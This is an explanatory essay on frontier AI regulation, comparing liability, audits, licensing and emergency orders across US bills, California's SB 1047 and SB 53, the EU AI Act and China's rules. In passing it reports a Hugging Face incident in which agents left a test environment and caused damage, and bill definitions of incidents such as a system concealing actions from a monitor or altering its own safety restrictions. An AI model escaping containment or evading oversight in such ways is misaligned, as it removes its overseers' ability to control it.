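Liability rules let developers go ahead but make them pay if the agent causes harm. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers who fail to take reasonable care, as Reason reported in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Liability does not forbid any research. It is weakest against the worst accidents, because a court cannot undo them and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

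An audit has an outsider check the developer's work, and its effect depends on who acts on the findings. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for regulating frontier AI eight days apart. OpenAI's proposal would not let the evaluator block a deployment, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed testing, in the manner of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared the proposals in *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and treats this as the central difference. It also warns that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs, including the institutions that would do the assessments, does not exist yet.

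A government can also order a developer to withdraw or hold back a particular model. The developer may work until the order arrives, and the government has to find a reason for issuing it. Where a licence is required, the developer can't start until the authority finds a reason to allow it.

### Why opponents call licensing a ban

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a licence for release. According to Reason, developers of advanced AI would need testing and approval from the Department of Energy before deployment, and would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that deployed without complying would be fined $1 million a day. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".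 MIRI welcomed it in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a step toward preventing catastrophe. Because the approval applies to deployment, a laboratory could still train and study a model that the department had refused to approve.

People call licensing a "ban" more often than other kinds of enforcement because it forbids the activity by default. An authority can halt all developers by doing nothing. If it has too few staff, even developers of harmless systems must wait, though no official decided that they should. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof, because an applicant must show that its model is safe, whereas a government issuing an order must show that a model is dangerous. Showing safety is harder, given the limits of evaluations. Officials also have reason to be cautious, since they will answer for approving a system that later kills people, while hardly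 anyone will blame them for a discovery that came two years late.

None of this makes licensing a ban in the ordinary sense. American regulators approve dozens of new drugs a year, and airlines fly aircraft whose designs the FAA had to certify first. Drug companies and aircraft makers know roughly what evidence regulators require, and they can produce it. A legislature can also soften the default, for instance by treating an application as approved if the authority misses a deadline. The case for calling licensing a ban is much stronger when the criteria are vague or nobody knows how to meet them, because the licence then depends on an official's judgment and may never come. CSIS, a Washington think tank, finds in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the strictest American approaches to regulating frontier models have failed, while more moderate ones have become law.

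### Three proposals before Congress

In 2026 members of the House introduced two bills on frontier models, and Anthropic circulated a third. None of the three would require developers to get a license before training or releasing a model.

| Proposal | What it requires | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Approval needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Prescriptive: the ability to stop, restrict and shut down a system | Department of Homeland Security | The same department, after an incident | None |
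| FRONTIER Act | Process: a safety framework, risk assessments, audits and reports | Outside auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | None, but large developers must register |
| Anthropic's draft | Process: testing, a safety framework and reports | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | A federal judge, at that department's request, if the risk is imminent | None |
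| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for comparison | Submission of a system for government testing | Department of Energy | The same department, by withholding approval | Approval before deployment |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would apply to companies that offer outsiders an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing, at market prices, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to halt the model's output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill exempts systems that an organisation provides only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It also would not cover a company that used its model only in house, however large the model.

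This standard is prescriptive, and like such standards usually do, it requires a specific feature, the switch, without setting how fast or how reliably it must work. The Department of Homeland Security could add such terms. The department would have 90 days to issue its rule and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to comply for three months before they saw any official guidance on how. Developers who publish a model's weights also can't shut down copies that others have downloaded, so if the rule covered those copies, nobody could comply with it for an open model. The department could avoid that result, because the bill requires it to consider how companies make weights available.

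The AI Kill Switch Act lets the government order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended behaviour would qualify, but so would some events that harm nobody, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor or altering its safety restrictions without permission. The response must be proportionate. An appeal would not suspend the order and would fail if the department did not answer it within five days. Incidents inside "structured testing" do not count, which protects researchers who deliberately provoke bad behaviour. This exemption would also have made the Hugging Face incident hard to classify, because those agents started in a test and then left the environment meant to contain them.

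The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is mostly a process standard, and its duties grow with the size of the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its risks by the time of release. A developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to write a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it had done so. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also need a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce, who would report at least every six months. Because the verifier would judge whether the framework itself is good enough, the bill addresses, at least on paper, the problem of a company that follows a weak framework perfectly.

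This process includes a performance test, in which the verifier must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk far enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill penalizes developers for skipping the assessment, refusing access or misleading the government, but not for failing the test. A developer that fails must tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate, and the developer must include the opinion in a report to the government. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then issue an order.

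Under one clause of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, since the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the department has no stated power to reject it because of what the company plans to build. The penalty is $10,000 a day. The Act also lets development continue if no verifier ever qualifies, because the duty to hire one starts no earlier than a year after the department has licensed a verifier with room for clients. By contrast, the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill lasts until the new department is fully staffed.

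Emergency orders are the part of the FRONTIER Act that could stop research. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. By default, the order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. The bill does not require that a remedy exist before the Secretary acts, so a model might stay suspended indefinitely if its developer could not fix the danger. An indefinite suspension would be a ban on that model, though the rest of the company's work could continue.

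The department may raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but not lower it. If dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, as algorithmic progress suggests they will, the bill will not cover dangerous models below 10²⁶ operations until Congress amends it. The legislation tracker LegiScan listed the bill in September as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, has much the same content but weaker enforcement. Developers would write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, according to Business Today in *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. If an evaluator found an imminent risk, the Commerce Department could ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, but it could not suspend the model itself, and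 no other agency could act. The company could pay its own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Truthout criticises this provision as a conflict of interest in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for its annual audits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as CNA noted in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It was still an early, private draft on 5 November, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

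Under the draft, a judge could suspend a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures with a somewhat longer list of causes, and California's SB 53 has similar language. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. Officials would not have to wait for 50 deaths, since the test concerns what a model might do. But because the risk must be imminent, a model that slowly made biological weapons easier to build, with no particular attack in view, might never meet the test. Neither proposal specifies a numerical probability of harm that would justify suspension.

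### Where Aguirre's tiers become a prohibition

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes regulation that becomes stricter as risk rises, from light duties to something close to a ban. He is concerned with systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks present systems usually lack at least one of these. For example, a program may be brilliant at one task, or good at many but dependent on constant supervision. Developers of the lowest-risk systems would notify the government of what they were building, while developers of the highest-risk systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development as well as before deployment.

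A notification requirement cannot amount to a ban unless an official may refuse to accept the notification. A requirement to present evidence of safety before release is more burdensome, because a company could spend a billion dollars on a model and then be unable to sell it. But the company would still have the model and could study the fault, repair it and apply again. If a developer must guarantee safety before development, it has no such model to study and can learn only from weaker systems.

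The demand for a guarantee matters as much as the timing. A developer might show that the chance of losing control is below a limit that officials accept, but a guarantee suggests something nearer to proof. Aguirre argues that superhuman general AI would be "inherently uncontrollable", because nobody can control what they can neither understand nor predict. If he is right, no developer could ever give the guarantee for such a system, and the top tier would prohibit it. His subtitle openly calls for closing "the gates" to these systems. He also allows that people may choose to build more powerful AI later, once they have the science and institutions to do it safely, so the top tier works as a conditional prohibition. If a laboratory does find a way to establish control in advance, it could meet the same requirement and obtain a licence. Whether the requirement works as a ban or a licensing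 condition therefore depends on the state of engineering and can't be settled from the text alone.

Other parts of the plan are easier to classify. Aguirre wants hard caps on the compute that anyone may use to train or run a model. No safety case would allow a developer to exceed the cap, so this is a ban defined by quantity. He would also make developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three properties, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had taken every reasonable care. Safe harbours would exempt more limited and controllable systems. Strict liability does not forbid any system, but if the possible damage were larger than any insurer would cover, investors might refuse to fund the work, which could affect a company in much the same way as a ban.

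### The June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for 19 days. The government had concluded that their safeguards were not enough to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents, according to Lieu, who cites the episode in arguing for his kill switch bill. Amodei said the concern was vague and came from a misunderstanding, but maintained that the government should have the power to restrict dangerous technologies, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

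The legal basis was therefore trade law. Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends a controlled item abroad or shares controlled technology with foreign nationals. The department's authority over civilian technology comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Such controls are not aimed at American customers, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone, probably because a service with millions of users has no quick way to establish their nationality. The Institute for Law & AI says the directive was in practice an order to withdraw the models from the public, and calls the outcome "a de facto licensing regime". No statute required approval before release, but a company with a model of similar ability now had to consider whether it could keep selling that model without the government's consent.

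An order that blocks access to a model stops customers from using it and stops outside researchers, including those who look for safety faults, from studying it through the public service. The model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and unless the order goes further, the developer's staff can keep testing the model, use it to write code, and train its successor. A strict control might affect some of this internal work too, because export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign employee as an export. The June directive reportedly restricted access but did not halt training, and it named two models, so customers could turn to older ones. Blocking access deals with much of the problem if the main worry is misuse by hackers, but it does little about recursive self-improvement or what a company's agents may do inside the company. It may also deprive outsiders of the means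 to check.

Lieu objects that the government had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a narrower emergency order that restricts particular users, purposes or channels of access, and would have to state what would end the order. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

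Anthropic's draft would limit the government further. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. The events of June support him. The Commerce Department acted alone that month, but under the draft it would have had to persuade a judge that a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, was imminent. Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the flaw, so the models might well have stayed online while the two sides argued.

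## The objection that safety rules amount to a ban on research

Most opponents of AI safety bills accept that the text does not forbid research. They object to what they expect to happen once the bill is law, and their argument has four steps:

1. The rule applies to research as well as to products.
2. Researchers cannot comply with it, or cannot afford to.
3. Research therefore stops, or moves elsewhere.
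4. A rule with that effect is a ban.

The objection is strongest when nobody can comply, because the rule is then a de facto ban regardless of intent. If a rich company can comply and a university cannot, the work continues in fewer places. That may be bad for science, but a legislature can fix it with a grant or an exemption. Research also continues if it moves from California to Texas, although California can no longer regulate how people do it.

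### Howard's argument about general-purpose tools

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that no developer can make a general-purpose model safe. A language model, like a computer or a pen, can be used for almost anything, and a pen maker cannot ensure that nobody writes a blackmail letter. A developer that must ensure its model is harmless can therefore only keep the model on its own computers and offer outsiders a narrow, filtered service. Outsiders can then query the model but cannot fine-tune it or examine its weights, as many researchers need to do.

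Howard expects such a rule to concentrate power in the few companies whose staff keep full access. Others would try to steal the weights or train their own models, perhaps by pooling gaming chips over the internet, and to stop them a government would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. He would regulate use instead, by punishing people who misuse models, making owners of dangerous equipment such as DNA printers secure it, and requiring anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* illustrates the same view with hammers. A society can license everyone who buys one, or it can sell them freely and prosecute assault.

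The hammer comparison is persuasive when a single misuse does limited damage, but neither prosecution nor liability can undo an engineered epidemic. Howard's reasoning is also much stronger against a rule that demands a guarantee than against one that demands reasonable precautions. Carmakers, for example, can fit working brakes even though they cannot prevent reckless driving.

Howard also claims that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face incident counts against this claim, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Howard could answer that running an agent, even in a test, is already a use, but then the rules he prefers would also apply to part of AI research.

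### Research that depends on other people's models

A legislature can avoid regulating universities by covering only very expensive models. One version of the objection still applies, because researchers who could never afford to train a frontier model often study one that a company has released. If the company stops releasing weights, these researchers lose what they study, even though the law places no duty on them.

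Howard (2024) wrote in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission on the California bill, that nearly all academic AI research, including research on safety and security, relies on open source. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, raised the same concern in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused its model, and that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models".

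How much researchers would lose depends on which models a rule covers. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* acknowledged that nobody had yet openly released a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the bill's threshold. Meta's largest open model in 2024, a version of Llama 3.1, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Academics could therefore have kept using the models they already had. They would have lost out later, if the best open models had passed the threshold and their developers had decided that releasing them was too risky.

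### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both chambers passed it in August. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

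The cost of a training run is roughly

cost ≈ (*C* ÷ *r*) × *p*

where *C* is the number of operations, *r* the number that one chip performs in an hour and *p* the hourly price of a chip. A leading chip of 2024 performed perhaps 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ therefore took about 70 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour came to $140 million. A university with 1,000 such chips would have needed eight years. If the price of computing had halved, the same run would have cost $70 million and the bill would no longer have covered it, because a model had to exceed both limits.

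A developer did not need anybody's approval to start training a covered model, but it first had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for "critical harms" and when it would order a shutdown. These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request.

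The bill therefore did apply to research, since its first duties came before training. But its ban on dangerous models applied later and had an exception. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or use it internally except for work "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance. If a laboratory found that its new model could help design a virus, it could keep testing and retraining the model, but could not have it write code for the next model until the risk was no longer unreasonable.

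Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI". She accepted that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but she was calling for much larger public investment in university research, which could have pushed some of them above it. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) that public and philanthropic organisations, not only large companies, might train covered models. An organisation able to spend $100 million on one model could probably have paid for a protocol and an audit. Public universities may not have been covered, because the bill's definition of a "person" listed companies, individuals and nongovernmental organisations.

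### Whether developers could have complied

An early version of SB 1047 exempted a developer from most duties if the developer could show, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because a developer could learn what a model was able to do only by training it, and said the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that the exemption made little sense and removed it in June. But the Chamber had exaggerated the effect, because a developer that didn't qualify for the exemption could still train the model if it carried out the duties.

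The committee maintained that the bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold" and that it did not create a licensing regime. But its own analysts found that developers might have been unable to meet one requirement, which kept them responsible for the safety of their models even after other people had fine-tuned them with nearly a third as much compute as the original training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. OpenAI's guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Other people could therefore alter a model with one 65-millionth of the data used to train it, and no developer could test every such alteration in advance.

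Until August the bill also required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A group of Caltech researchers described this as a requirement to prove safety and called it "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill expressly stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The legislature nevertheless replaced the requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care".

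Assurance concerns how confident a developer can be about the model, while care concerns the developer's conduct. If the science of evaluation is poor, even the most diligent company may lack the confidence that assurance requires. American courts have long applied the care standard to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, and a careful defendant can win even if somebody was hurt. Under SB 1047, courts would have considered, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models, so the most careful laboratory could nearly always have argued that it met the standard. Brookings concludes that the change from assurance to care made the bill more predictable and probably less rigorous.

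Critics of an earlier draft warned that the state could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". They were referring to a clause that required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. The legislature later removed the clause.

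Under the final bill, the state could impose civil fines on a developer of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one, but only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for this condition, and Brookings considers it the amendment that weakened the bill most.

Supporters disputed the prediction that research would leave California. Wiener argued that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters to Miami. Bengio (2024) expected the bill to encourage research on AI safety, since companies would need better tests and safeguards to comply. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Both forecasts are plausible because a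 safety rule can shift money from one kind of research to another, but neither side could show how large the shift would be.

### The shutdown duty and open weights

Open-weight models were the hard case for SB 1047, as they are for the AI Kill Switch Act. Users downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in one month, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's AI reforms scare all developers, not just Big Tech*. A duty to shut down every copy would therefore have effectively banned the open release of models above the threshold.

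Early drafts left room for that reading. In June the legislature limited the duty to derivatives, including unmodified copies, that the developer controlled, but the text still mentioned "a covered model" without qualification. In August, after this amendment, Li published her warning that a "kill switch" would devastate open source. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement did not extend to models outside the developer's control. Brookings finds the June wording ambiguous enough to make Li's reading at least understandable. The final text removed the ambiguity by limiting the whole duty to models "controlled by a developer".

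Open release would still have carried a legal risk. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and according to Brookings, someone with less than $2.50 and 45 minutes could strip the safeguards from the open models of the time. For that reason alone, a court might have decided that publishing a dangerous model's weights was careless. Supporters accepted this risk. Their explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, told developers that they could release a covered model openly if they first tested it and reasonably judged the risk acceptable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener held that the bill put the work of reducing risk on the original developer without unduly burdening everyone downstream.

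This would have meant paperwork for a harmless model, but it might well have ruled out open release of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until someone found a way to make safeguards permanent. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments, because they can hardly track what others do to their code.

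Dean Ball objected to what the bill might become. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he imagines a new agency whose staff find few catastrophic models to police. Meanwhile, parents start to teach their children at home with AI, teachers' unions complain to legislators, and the legislators turn to the one agency that understands the models. The agency starts to question developers' safety certificates and gains more staff and wider powers as a reward. The version of the bill Ball was discussing would also have let officials lower the compute threshold for fine-tuned models as far as they liked. The final text limited that power by adding the $10 million cost test, which officials could not change. Ball's broader prediction is harder to test because it covers ten or twenty years. A legislature with no agency in place might also react to a scandal by passing a worse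 law.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, so it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system while leaving out smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He worried that this would give the public a false sense of security, but he did not call the bill a ban on research. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

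The two parts of this criticism would have opposite effects on a rule's scope. A rule based on where a system is used would exempt large models in harmless roles, as Howard wanted. But a rule that also covered small, specialised models would apply to far more university laboratories than SB 1047 did, because those are the models that universities can afford to train.

Newsom then asked Li and two other scholars to lead a study of frontier AI policy. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

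| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Duties tied to the start of training | Security measures, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
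| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden, unless release would breach the developer's own framework |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat, where there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is almost entirely a process standard. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The law therefore covers activity inside the laboratory, but only by requiring reports. A university is unlikely to train a frontier model, and one that did would have to do little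 more than publish basic information about it, unless the university had $500 million in revenue from all sources.

The largest companies had already published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so it is difficult to argue that researchers cannot comply with the law. Some supporters of SB 1047 think SB 53 is too easy to comply with, since a developer can comply fully and still release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, if its framework allows the release.

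### Europe's exemptions for research

The European Union addressed the objection by writing research exemptions into its 2024 AI Act. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. A company can therefore experiment with a planned commercial product under Article 2(8), and a university can keep running a finished model for research under Article 2(6).

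For research of this kind, the claim that the rule applies to science as well as products is mostly false, but the exemptions have limits. Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial of a diagnostic system on patients. Article 2(6) does not protect a model if its developer also has a commercial purpose, which is common in laboratories that work with companies. A university that publishes its model's weights for anyone to use may no longer be able to claim that the model serves only research. Whether it has then placed the model on the market depends partly on whether the release is part of a commercial activity.

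The duties that begin at release also affect earlier work. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must document how it trained the model and publish a summary of the training data, so it has to keep records from the start. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed, calls for some of that assessment during training. None of this prevents experiments, but it adds work to those that lead to a product.

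Academics who modify other people's models have a little more protection. Under guidance the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who fine-tunes a model generally counts as its new provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the original training compute, and hardly any academic project comes close to that.

The exemptions also leave some dangers unregulated. A developer could train a model with alarming abilities and keep it in the laboratory for months, and Article 2(8) would probably exempt much of the developer's work there. Lawyers disagree about when a company's purely internal use of a model counts as putting a system into service. The test that led to the Hugging Face incident is roughly the kind of activity the exemption describes. A broader exemption gives researchers more freedom but leaves more of the early stages of development, where some of the recent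 trouble has begun, outside the law.

### China's 2023 rules on generative AI

China came closer than California or the EU to imposing a requirement that no developer could meet. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft measures for generative AI. They would have required generated content to be true and accurate, and providers to guarantee the truthfulness of their training data. If a service produced forbidden content, the provider would have had three months to retrain the model to prevent a recurrence.

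Some commentators read the draft as a ban on language models, and taken literally it was close to one. A language model predicts likely text, which is sometimes false. A service that answered ten million questions a day with 99.9 per cent accuracy, which no chatbot could manage in 2023, would still break the rule 10,000 times a day. The draft did not directly forbid anyone to write a paper or train a model in private, but it would have left companies with little they could sell from their research.

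The final measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, replaced the guarantee with a duty to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. They also replaced the requirement on training data with a similar duty to improve its quality, and dropped the three-month deadline. A new clause excluded companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Political limits on content remained, and services that could influence public opinion still needed a security assessment and registration.

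Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures came into force. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled the best American systems at mathematics and programming. Chinese developers could evidently work under the final text, but their success does not show that they could have worked under the draft. Regulators rewrote the draft quickly, which suggests that they also doubted developers could comply with it.

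The objection was therefore correct about the draft measures but wrong about the final ones, which the same regulator issued on the same subject within about three months. The difference was one requirement in the draft that nobody could meet. Some proposed American standards may have the same problem.

### Research after the rules took effect

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models three days later and released GPT-5 on 7 August. Google and Anthropic released new frontier models that autumn. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's law caused the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June or Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run.

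European researchers have lost access to some models, however. Lofgren's letter cites Meta's decision in 2024 not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Meta's licences later denied people and companies based in the EU the right to build on the multimodal Llama 4 models. The company blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its complaints were as much about data protection as about the AI Act. Regulation did narrow what researchers may study in this case. The research exemptions were already law, but they protect researchers only from the regulator and cannot make a foreign company share its model.

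The record is good evidence that companies can comply with duties to publish, assess and report without stopping frontier development. It does not support the same conclusion about stricter rules, because legislators have mostly enacted requirements that the leading companies were already close to meeting, and have rejected or softened the rest. Nobody has observed how a frontier laboratory would behave under SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, or under a licence for training. The record is also short. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and a company may take a duty less seriously before anyone can enforce it.

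A list of releases also cannot show what would have happened without the rules. It omits projects that companies abandoned on their lawyers' advice, and a model released in March might otherwise have been released in January. To measure such delays, economists would need to compare similar developers inside and outside a law's scope. But there are very few frontier developers, and most of them sell in both California and Europe.

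Italy is a rare case where the effects of a stricter intervention have been measured, although it restricted the use of a model rather than research on one. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for evading the block rose, so many people appear to have found a way around it.

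### Compliance costs for smaller laboratories and universities

There are few reliable figures for what the new rules cost. The most widely quoted European numbers are forecasts from 2021, before the AI Act took its final form. In a study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk AI product. That estimate is for products such as medical devices and recruitment software, and the EU has since postponed the duties on companies that make them. It is of little use for estimating the cost of rules for frontier models.

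The main worry for small organisations is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose that a safety framework, the tests behind it and the lawyers who check it cost $4 million a year. This would add 4 per cent to the budget of a company that spends $100 million on training, but 80 per cent to that of a laboratory that spends $5 million. Howard warned that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build general-purpose models if the law made the models' creators liable for misuse. A revenue or cost threshold would address much of this concern, as long as legislators keep it above what small laboratories spend, but it may also discourage companies from growing past it.

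Data protection law suggests that a rule can greatly affect small developers when it doesn't exempt them. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have misused people's data, so losing them may not have harmed the public. The regulation also applied to small developers with a few thousand users, whereas California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for a handful of very large companies.

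Universities face a different risk, because a careless definition could make them "developers" even though they sell nothing. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act, its law on frontier models, that excluded accredited colleges and universities from the definition of a large developer to the extent that they were engaged in academic research.

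## Standards that nobody can yet meet

A developer that cannot comply with a safety rule may ask the legislature to drop it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks the legislature should keep the rule and withhold permission. Whether that turns the rule into a ban depends on why the developer cannot comply.

### Russell's reply to developers

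In his written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell described the principle that providers must show a product meets stated safety criteria before they sell it, which he finds in the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches. He wrote "so be it" of cases where this is not possible.

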